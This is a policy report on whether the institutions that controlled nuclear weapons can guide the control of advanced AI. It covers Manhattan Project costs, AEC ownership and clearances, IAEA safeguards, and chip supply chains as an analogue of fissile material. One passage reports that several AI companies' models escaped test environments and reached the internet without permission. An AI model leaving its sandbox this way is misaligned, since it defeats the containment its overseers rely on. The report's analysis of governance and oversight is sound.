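# Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and advanced AI breaks down for national security

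## The analogy between nuclear weapons and advanced AI, and the question it raises

The nuclear analogy is the inference that the institutions that controlled nuclear weapons are a guide to controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These systems write prose and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies build them and sell access to the public. People who fear that a terrorist group or hostile state could misuse these systems, or that no one will be able to control them, often look to the years after 1945. Governments then faced another new technology that could kill on an enormous scale, and on the usual account they kept it under control.

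With its steps made explicit, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons threatened catastrophe, and the threat stayed contained.
2. Three arrangements contained it: states kept the weapons to themselves, guarded the material that a weapon needs, and kept the know-how secret.
3. Advanced AI is about as dangerous, or soon will be.
4. Governments should therefore secure AI by the same means.

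Line 4 does not follow from the other three without a further premise, which often goes unstated. The premise is that AI shares the features that let those arrangements work, such as few builders, a scarce ingredient and knowledge that a government can keep secret. Someone can think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still reject the conclusion, because AI lacks those features.

Line 2 is also less secure than it looks. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, accepts that the outcome was good. President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states would have the bomb within a decade, and today nine do. But the essay attributes much of this to superpower pressure and cost. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes under pressure from Washington, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the expense, while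 India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. The essay also points out how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to nuclear war. If that reading is right, the record supports a weaker lesson than the analogy needs, which is that the institutions worked when a great power backed them, and with some luck. The Azerbaijani site Minval carried the essay in Russian translation, and Digi24 summarised it in Romanian as *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*.

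### Who makes the comparison

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others at the company have argued that AI needs an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes are not used to make weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes their proposal and rejects it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, The Irish Times (2026) reported in January. In a speech in June, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the capabilities of the newest models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*). The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race in February 2025 as "Manhattan Project 2", after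 the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), who cites Wright's remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over all others in public debate.

These speakers draw the analogy differently. Ratcliffe likens the model to the weapon, while Amodei's remark about China likens the chip to it. Altman's comparison is about an inspectorate, and Wright's is about a race to build something first, which is nearly the opposite of containment. The analogy could therefore lead someone to want a crash programme, an export ban, a UN agency or a state monopoly, all of which have nuclear precedents.

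Amodei makes the comparison more carefully than some people who quote him. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he treats cars, airplanes and drugs as the best comparison for now, and models his regulatory plan on aviation. He writes that the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments may then need harsher measures. The Russian and Romanian versions of the *Foreign Affairs* essay include the phrase about nuclear materials but leave out that he was describing what may happen later.

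In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, draws on the nuclear age to argue for global regulation and government ownership of AI. He sees a double standard in letting companies build a technology that one of their own chiefs compares with weapons material, when no government lets a private company build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. His example, which he admits sounds outlandish, is that the European Union should buy Anthropic. Daalder concedes that nuclear weapons require fissile material, industrial infrastructure and the resources of a state, whereas the barriers around advanced AI "are falling by the month". He means this as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to doubt that owning one company, or several, would do much to contain the technology.

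### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs a design, fissile material and the engineering to combine them. The fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium. When one of its atoms splits, it releases particles that split other atoms, and in a sufficient mass this chain reaction runs fast enough to explode. A country needs large plants to enrich uranium or breed plutonium in a reactor. The engineering covers the precisely shaped parts, conventional explosives and electronics that bring the material together at the right instant. The design is information, so a spy can steal it by copying or memorizing it, but he can't steal an enrichment plant that way.

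A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of the day, requires different inputs from a nuclear weapon. Its developer needs AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running large models, and enough electricity to power many thousands of them. The chips' combined processing power is called compute. The developer also needs data, methods, and staff who know those methods, including the unpublished ones.

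All of this comes together in a training run, the one-time computation that produces the model. The chips process a huge amount of text and other material. At each step the model makes a prediction, the software measures the error, and the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that its next prediction is slightly better. These numbers, called the model weights, are saved in a file when the run ends. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training or knowing much about how the developer did it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

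The instructions for building a nuclear weapon are easy to copy, but the weapon also contains fissile material, which is hard to produce. Training an AI model uses up chip time and electricity, and the finished model can be copied as easily as the weapon's instructions. Someone who steals or downloads the model still needs chips to run it, but running one copy takes far fewer than training did.

### Four differences

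States built nuclear weapons and still hold all of them, whereas private companies build advanced AI, under strong commercial pressure and faster than governments write rules, a contrast that the *Foreign Affairs* essay stresses. Gibbons points out that in the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, while the head of an AI company can decide to release a model, with any harm coming later through strangers who misuse it. She quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog" to such a release. Daalder sees private ownership of AI as a mistake that governments ought to correct. The fact of private ownership doesn't settle which of them is right. Legislatures can change the law that allows it, but this is difficult now that the companies have customers, investors and products in daily use.

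AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that movements of nuclear assets are easy to notice, while almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once its developer has openly released it. An AI Frontiers essay similarly argues that plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable, meaning that access to them can be restricted, and that AI has no equivalent resource. Chips come closest because a handful of firms dominate their production, but the essay considers this advantage temporary and incomplete, given reports of large-scale smuggling to China and steady gains from better methods. The essay also reasons that models will spread because companies profit from making them widely available, but a company can sell a model's answers to millions of people over the internet without releasing its weights. Copying is a danger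 when a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, and how often either happens is an empirical question.

AI also has far more ordinary uses than nuclear technology. The AI Frontiers essay notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that even this use raises worries about weapons. Offices, hospitals, banks and schools use AI as well as armies, and the essay concludes that it is "not a weapon at all". A rule on AI may therefore affect anyone who writes software, while a rule on plutonium affects few people outside the nuclear industry. The essay adds that even a crude bomb changes a state's standing overnight, whereas the value of AI rises gradually, so regulators have no obvious line between having it and not having it. It allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might create such a line.

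The essay was published in June 2025, and its doubts about whether AI could really help people build weapons of mass destruction date from then. A year later, Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, one of his own company's models, as proof that frontier models endanger the financial system and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He has an interest in people believing that his products are powerful. Still, a general-purpose technology can have weapon-like uses, and the objection that AI is not a weapon is less decisive in 2026 than it seemed in 2025.

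Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what an atomic bomb does. AI has produced no comparable event to create the public fear that keeps governments going through the difficulty of building strict institutions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta recently admitted that their models had escaped test environments and reached the internet without permission. The *Foreign Affairs* essay considers these incidents too ambiguous, and too remote from most people's lives, to sustain a political demand for oversight. Daalder interprets them differently, writing that the technology has now demonstrated what it can do, against real companies that never agreed to take part. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), gives a reason why a decisive moment may never come. It argues that AI is more likely to cause disruption that cascades from one system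 to the next, and that the sudden destruction of a nuclear strike is a misleading picture of this harm. If so, people who wait for an AI Hiroshima before acting may fail to respond to the more likely danger.

### Hatz's review

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues against critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that a list of differences does not by itself make an analogy useless. Her paper is the most systematic review of the literature so far. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that pairs terms such as "nonproliferation", "arms control" or "Atoms for Peace" with artificial intelligence. She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and added works from reference lists. The final set contained 43 works that were mainly concerned with AI risk or governance and drew explicitly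 on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendation, and works that only propose extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons.

She sorts them into four problem areas. The first covers early nuclear history, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the first plans for international control. The second covers strategy between rival powers, including proposals to deter a rival from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening its AI infrastructure. The third covers international institutions and agreements, and the fourth covers domestic safety regulation.

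These works often draw discouraging lessons for anyone who wants to copy the nuclear model, most clearly about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Allan Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi warned that secrecy damages an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. On strategy, Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many non-military uses.

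Hatz argues that critics overlook how most of these writers use the nuclear case, which is for purposes that do not require close similarity. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and the security dilemma, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how an AI rivalry would differ. It can also provide warnings by showing that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. And it widens the range of what people are willing to discuss, since serious governments once considered handing their most powerful weapon to an international body.

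This seems right as a defence of studying the comparison, but it does little to support the argument in the numbered list above. Line 4 is a direct policy transfer, which Hatz herself says would require a close similarity that other uses of the analogy don't need. Her sample of forty-three works shows that scholars find the analogy fruitful. It can't show that the analogy is sound, because her criteria select people who found something to learn from the nuclear case and filter out many who only judged the comparison. Nor does it establish whether a state monopoly, guarded material and official secrecy would work on AI, or what their drawbacks would be.

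### Reach as the yardstick

A determined enough government could perhaps secure almost anything, but how far into ordinary life would it have to go to secure AI? People who use the nuclear analogy and their critics mostly pass over this question. This report uses "reach" to mean how many firms, machines, people and publications a security institution must license, inspect, watch or restrict, and how intrusively.

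Both halves of the definition matter, because they can move in opposite directions. A state that took over five AI companies outright would intrude deeply on very few firms. A rule obliging every large customer of a data centre to prove its identity would intrude lightly on a great many. Any comparison with the Cold War has to keep count of both, in three domains:

- **Industry**: which companies need permission to build, sell, export or hire, and whether private ownership survives at all.
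- **Computing**: which machines an authority must register or monitor, from specialised data centres down, conceivably, to equipment in offices and homes, and how much it learns about what people do with them.
- **Speech**: which research papers, program code and model weights people may publish, and what specialists may tell one another.

The differences that critics name suggest that securing AI would take security institutions further into civilian industry, computing and speech than they went during the Cold War. Private companies build AI, so security officials would enter firms that already serve the public. Because model weights can be copied, oversight could also extend to anyone who holds a copy, and to publication. AI has many uses, so security measures would affect more people, and their consent would be harder to win because no event like Hiroshima has shown them the danger.

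But that is a hypothesis, and it may be wrong if only a few companies can afford a frontier training run and only a few factories can make the chips. A government might then control the dangerous part of AI by watching a small number of large sites, and its reach would stay narrow for as long as those limits lasted. The answer may also differ by domain, since governments might control computing more than they did at any point in the Cold War, and speech less. The question is probably domestic before it is international. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast conversation about nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI at home the harder and more urgent task, as they think it was with nuclear weapons.

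Six kinds of evidence can test the hypothesis. Historical records show how far the US government went in owning and guarding nuclear technology, which provides the baseline for comparison. Engineering evidence can show whether chips could be a bottleneck for AI as fissile material was for nuclear weapons, and measurements of how quickly new capabilities spread limit estimates of how long any bottleneck would last. Statutes and court rulings show where secrecy has already conflicted with the freedom to publish, including publishing computer code. Theory helps in analyzing a dangerous technology that is easy to acquire, a case that never arose in the nuclear age. Governments' conduct towards AI developers so far shows what officials do when they have to decide. The main proposals for controlling AI need the same scrutiny, since each would require inspecting different things.

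## The historical record: how the American state owned and guarded the atom

People who want a Manhattan Project or a state monopoly for AI tend to be thinking of the United States in the 1940s and 1950s. The federal government then paid for nearly all nuclear work in the country, owned the plants and the bomb material, and investigated the people who had access to them. But private companies did most of the work, and the government began to allow some private ownership within a decade.

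### What the Manhattan Project cost and who ran it

The wartime programme had cost about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Most of this money went into making fissile material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants enriched uranium, took 63 percent, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, took only 4 percent.

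Other accounts give a larger total. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts spending at $2.2 billion by the end of the war. In a monthly table from the official history, spending reaches that sum only in December 1946, so the department's figure seems to include more than a year of peacetime spending. On either figure, the bomb cost less than the B-29 bomber, which cost about $3 billion according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

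Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to estimate the size of the workforce in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944, but turnover was so high that it made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Construction at Hanford lost and replaced an average of a fifth of its workforce every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945, although the hiring figures may count some people twice.

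Most of these people worked for contractors. Du Pont, the chemical company, built Hanford and ran it during the war. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Such sites were "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government owned the land, the buildings and what they produced, and it paid the running costs. The contractor supplied managers, engineers and workers, often for a fixed fee.

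The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over the programme in January 1947 and kept the contractors. In its *Ninth Semiannual Report* (1951), the AEC told Congress that replacing them with government employees could have stopped production. It thought experienced companies would finish new projects faster, and it hoped their involvement would prepare for an eventual end to the government monopoly. But the contractors learned things about nuclear technology that their competitors could not, so the AEC tried to bring in more firms.

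A "state monopoly" on nuclear technology therefore meant public ownership and public money, with large private companies running the plants, rather than government scientists working in government laboratories. Someone who wants to copy this arrangement for AI could leave today's engineers and managers in their jobs, but would find it harder to determine what the government would have to own.

### What Congress put in public hands

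Congress gave the AEC its powers in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The agency owned all fissile material in the country, including any produced later, and previous owners were due compensation. Nobody could possess the material without the AEC's permission. The agency also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, though smaller research facilities could stay in private hands. The Act made private manufacture of atomic weapons a crime. Even the AEC could produce them only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

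A company that ran one of the AEC's production plants had to accept frequent inspections, obey the agency's security rules, and get permission to subcontract any of the work. These terms were intrusive, but the government could write them into the contract because it was paying for everything.

Other parts of the Act affected people who had no contract with the government. Anyone who sold, received or exported mined uranium needed a licence, except for trivial quantities. The government reserved the uranium under public land for itself. AEC staff could inspect private land for deposits without the owner's consent, but they needed consent for exploratory work such as drilling.

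Congress also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and promised compensation for the patents it revoked. Anyone whose invention had such a use, even if it also had other uses, had to report it to the AEC, usually within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it. This duty applied even to inventors who had never seen a secret document.

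The AEC had some freedom to decide where its own powers ended. It could add new substances to the list of fissile materials, and it judged when a research facility was large enough to matter. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues that the lines between peaceful and dangerous uses of a technology come out of political, legal and technical negotiation. She notes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a dispute about where the line was. She is responding to critics of the nuclear analogy, who often say that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. The 1946 Act partly supports her, since AEC officials did have to draw lines. But they could do so by estimating how much bomb material a plant would produce, and it's less obvious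 what an official should measure in an AI model.

### How public ownership loosened

By 1950, companies were telling the AEC that they wanted to finance and run reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium. In August 1954, Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a law that let companies own reactors under an AEC licence, but the government still owned the fuel.

Ten years later, Congress let companies own the fuel as well, though the government kept the weapons. Congress deleted its earlier finding that the country's defence and security required public ownership of the material, according to the US Code notes reprinted by CustomsMobile. It also added a provision that private ownership did not reduce the government's powers of control and regulation.

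As the nuclear industry moved into private hands, the government extended some of its security system to private firms, so giving up ownership did not necessarily reduce its reach. After 1954, a firm that wanted secret information for a nuclear business could apply for an access permit, but its employees still needed security clearances. The AEC created a lower grade of clearance, the L, for people who needed only limited access. Wellerstein (2021) explains in *How many people have Q Clearance?* that the L was originally meant to allow more private investment in nuclear technology.

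Daalder is right that no government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, but from 1964 American companies could own the kind of material that weapons are made from, because Congress had decided that licences and inspections gave the government enough control. The nuclear record could therefore be used to argue for licensing AI companies just as well as for buying them.

### Clearances and loyalty checks

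The AEC's personnel checks began with the Personnel Security Questionnaire. Colonel Charles Banks, an intelligence officer on the Manhattan Project, proposed the form, which asked every applicant about loyalty and personal history, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators* (2014). The AEC named its first three clearance levels P, S and Q after the form's initials. A person needed a Q clearance to see Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets.

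Contractors and licensees had to agree in writing not to let anyone see such information until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". According to the National Archives' *Classification 116*, the FBI also investigated companies and their top officers at the AEC's request. The caseload became so large that in 1951 the Bureau began lobbying for a change in the law. A year later Congress moved many of the cases to the Civil Service Commission, the federal personnel agency.

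Between January 1947 and the end of 1950, investigators looked into about 200,000 people, including the entire staff that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had inherited from the wartime project. The AEC reviewed some 2,300 of these cases further and cleared about 700 people. The remaining 1,600, less than 1 percent of everyone investigated, either left before a decision or failed to get clearance. This figure excludes people who never applied because they expected to fail, and it doesn't separate those who resigned from those the AEC turned down.

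Until September 1950, job applicants who failed the security check had no right to a hearing. People who did get a hearing could not question accusers whom the FBI had classed as confidential informants. AEC employees who failed the check lost their jobs, but contractors could keep employees who failed it in work that involved no secrets.

The loyalty programmes of the same period touched far more people, most of whom had nothing to do with the bomb. President Truman began his programme in 1947 out of fear of communist infiltration, and it covered more than two million federal workers, according to EBSCO's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. Ralph S. Brown's encyclopedia entry *Loyalty-Security Programs* counts "many millions", including the armed services, defence contractors and maritime workers. The Civil Service Commission later reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left federal employment,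 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty, as Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* notes.

### Was nuclear security deep but narrow?

A defender of the nuclear model could say that its security was very intrusive for the people inside it and barely noticeable for everyone else. If that's true, and AI would need much broader security, the hypothesis about reach looks stronger.

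The number of people involved mostly supports the description. Wellerstein calculates that the Manhattan Project employed about 0.2 percent of the American labour force at its peak. The 200,000 people investigated by the end of 1950 were roughly 0.3 percent of the labour force. The system has stayed small since then. Energy Department figures that Wellerstein obtained for 2018 to 2021 show that between 87,000 and 98,000 people held Q clearances, compared with about 1.25 million Americans who held Top Secret clearances in 2019.

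The AEC guarded its sites heavily. In 1950, the main sites under its Santa Fe office, which included Los Alamos, had one guard for every seven employees. Better alarms and fencing allowed the AEC to cut this to about one for every seventeen by mid-1953.

The programme's use of land and airspace is harder to describe as narrow. For its Savannah River plant, the AEC chose a tract of 200,000 acres in South Carolina with working farms on it. Owners could go to court if they disliked the government's offer. Air defence zones extended about 150 miles from the prohibited airspace at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. A circle of that radius covers some 70,000 square miles, about the area of Washington State. Pilots had to file a flight plan before entering, or Air Force fighters might come up to identify them. Filing a flight plan is a small burden, but it fell on people with no connection to nuclear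 work, as did the duty to report inventions.

The description seems fair for firms and workers, but less so for land, airspace and inventions. The loyalty programmes were broad, but they are weak evidence against the description because they arose from a fear of communists in government generally. They do show that the federal government was able and willing to screen millions of people using paper files. Nuclear security was therefore probably narrow because it only had to guard a small number of very large plants and the people who worked in them.

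### What the monopoly failed to hold

The worst leaks happened before the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) existed. *The Manhattan Project* (2010), by F. G. Gosling, a former chief historian of the Energy Department, recounts that Britain could not afford a full bomb programme during the war, so it accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, who gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, ending an American monopoly that Gosling calls "shortlived".

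Espionage probably saved Soviet scientists time and some mistakes, but they still had to build their own reactors and plants to make the material for a bomb. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet project took about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would not first have to build an equivalent of Hanford. A single successful theft could therefore do more damage than Fuchs did, even if a government protected AI as well as the Army protected the bomb.

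Toby Ord warned in his study of the Soviet spies that ideas can leak as well as weights. Hatz reports that Ord draws a practical lesson from this. A laboratory would have very little time for safety research if it put that work off until just before it reached powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind.

The American programme grew because the United States lost its monopoly. In January 1950 Truman directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Between the summer of 1950 and the first days of 1951, Congress approved $260 million and then another $1.065 billion for new facilities, on top of the AEC's regular budget. Together these sums equalled about 70 percent of the cost of the entire wartime programme, unadjusted for inflation. The expansion included Savannah River and a new uranium plant in Kentucky, so the government was adding sites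 it had to guard after its main rival had the bomb.

### How far one country's record can go

The United States, a democracy with a market economy, kept its fissile material in public ownership for eighteen years while private companies did the work. These arrangements failed to preserve its monopoly against a determined state. The American case shows that a free country can accept such controls, but that they do not reliably keep a secret.

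It's much harder to say what the ownership rules achieved. No company or private group in the United States built a bomb, but perhaps none could have afforded the plants, in which case the law made little difference. The Soviet state already owned industry, and its nuclear workforce grew to a similar size, which suggests that the demands of the technology shaped both programmes more than the Atomic Energy Act shaped the American one. Two cases are thin evidence, though, and the Soviet figure is an estimate.

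Timing limits the lesson further. Congress passed the 1946 Act when there was hardly any private nuclear industry. Almost everything the AEC took over in 1947 came from the Army, so few private owners had a reason to object. The contractors involved earned most of their money elsewhere and had no atomic products of their own to lose. The case therefore shows how a government can keep a technology it already owns, but offers little guidance on securing an industry that grew up without government.

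### Who pays for AI, and who owns it

The companies that build frontier AI also pay for most of it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The Veterans Breakfast Club puts the Manhattan Project's whole wartime cost at $30–50 billion in today's money, depending on how the dollars are converted. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 alone is between 14 and 24 times that amount.

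That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the American economy is also much larger now. In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project spent $939 million, or about 0.4 percent of US output. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is a little over 2 percent of today's US output, about five times the Manhattan Project's share. Some of that money goes to buildings and servers unrelated to frontier AI, and some of it goes abroad. But those two categories would have to make up four-fifths of the total for the rest to match the Manhattan Project's share of output.

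AI companies also have customers, which the bomb programme's contractors did not have for their atomic work. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios gave a similar figure for OpenAI in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but even half of either sum in a year would exceed the low estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money.

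A government can demand more of a company that depends on its money. The AEC could require inspections, background checks and approval of subcontractors because it paid the bills and was the only buyer. A government that buys AI services can write similar terms into its own contracts, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in other sales can afford to refuse them. To impose the same terms on the company's whole business, officials would need a law that applies to private property and private customers. The 1946 Act had such provisions for uranium dealers and inventors, but they affected a much smaller industry.

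A clearance system for AI staff who handle model weights and unpublished methods could be smaller than the AEC's, though just as intrusive for the people it covered. The AEC's programme led to investigations of 200,000 people in four years, whereas the leading AI laboratories employ thousands of people each. Clearances would not stop customers from misusing a model, which they can do without ever seeing its weights.

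Public ownership of AI would cost much more than public ownership of fissile material did in 1946. Congress then promised just compensation to anyone who owned such material, and presumably few people had a claim. A government that took over the largest data centres would owe compensation to companies that spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone. Licensing, which Congress chose for reactors in 1954, would avoid most of that expense. But the government would be imposing licences on AI companies that are already in business, whereas reactor companies needed a licence before they could start.

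## Engineering comparison: bomb material and AI chips

The nuclear analogy is strongest when it compares physical inputs. A bomb needs fissile material and a frontier training run needs a great many AI chips. Both inputs are scarce and expensive, and other people could in principle detect their acquisition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for treating chips as the point of control. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and their owners can refuse access to them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy once published and talent is hard to measure.

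*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls uranium "the linchpin of atomic power" and argues that AI chips now have similar strategic importance. It says that even rival states share an interest in keeping chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, as they did with uranium.

The production lines for bomb material and AI look alike. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). For AI, factories turn silicon into chips, which developers use to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and officials can measure quality at each stage, such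 as the enrichment level of uranium or the speed of a chip.

As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a chip is where processing happens, so it is closer to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than to the uranium itself. A data centre is like the enrichment plant, and the model it produces, which is a file, is like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors worry about most.

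### A supply chain with very few firms

An AI chip starts as a design from a company such as Nvidia. A factory, or "fab", prints the design onto silicon in many layers. The most advanced fabs do this with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, often eight to a server. An AI developer owns the data centre or, more commonly, rents time on the chips from a cloud company.

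The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chip manufacturing in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. They put Nvidia's share above 90 percent in the design of data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train AI models. These figures are several years old, but AI Frontiers still described ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as dominant in June 2025. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has a control list of equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each item on it has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

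A government that wanted to know where new AI chips were going could start with a handful of companies. This is an advantage over uranium, but it depends on a few firms staying ahead of everyone else at making advanced chips. Uranium-235 is scarce because it is rare in nature and hard to separate, which no competitor can change. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which suggests the chip lead could last a long time. Still, other firms have an incentive to catch up, and a government that cuts them off from the leaders' products strengthens that incentive. Some engineers already think it is possible to make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, though considerably less efficiently.

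### How inspectors keep track of bomb material

The IAEA organises its inspections around the "significant quantity". James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. An older edition of the agency's glossary, in a copy held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the same figure, along with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. The agency counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as equivalent to that 75 kilograms. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so ten tonnes contains about 70 kilograms, close to the agency's figure.

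These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, but some critics still think they are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group. They put the plutonium needed for a bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki at 6 kilograms for builders with little technical skill and 3 kilograms for those with a lot. The disagreement is serious, but it is only over a factor of two or three, and nobody thinks better methods will let someone build the same bomb with a gram.

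The agency then audits nuclear material somewhat like cash. A country declares how much it has and where. At each site, the opening stock plus arrivals minus departures should equal the closing stock, and any gap needs explaining. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check the declarations by counting items, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. They also seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to remeasure everything on the next visit.

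Measurement error limits this method at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within one part in a thousand, the error can reach 8 kilograms a year, which is one significant quantity. An auditor would not have this problem with chips, because they can be counted individually.

The agency's record at declared facilities is very good. Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility covered by a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement for states without nuclear weapons. The failures involved undeclared facilities. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and other governments did not learn how far it had got until after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under such agreements.

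Many countries have since accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 countries had both kinds of agreement in force in 2024, but the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them.

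### A significant quantity of chips

One possible counterpart to the 8 kilograms is the number of chips a frontier training run needs. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For example, a developer might want to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, using chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chips might achieve only 40 percent of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

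1. Each chip's useful speed is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
2. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7.776 million seconds.
3. In that time one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
4. The run therefore needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹, or about 160,000 chips.

To estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that a serious violation of an AI treaty would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year. The example of 160,000 chips running for 90 days falls within that range, since it is equivalent to about 40,000 chips running for a year.

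This conversion also shows why a fixed number of chips makes a poor threshold. A developer with a quarter of the chips can do the same run by taking four times as long, whereas someone with 2 kilograms of plutonium can't make a bomb by waiting. A chip threshold would have to combine the number of chips with their speed and the time available. The agency in charge would need to lower it as chips got faster and better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such controls at least once a year, while the IAEA has kept its plutonium figure through successive editions of its glossary.

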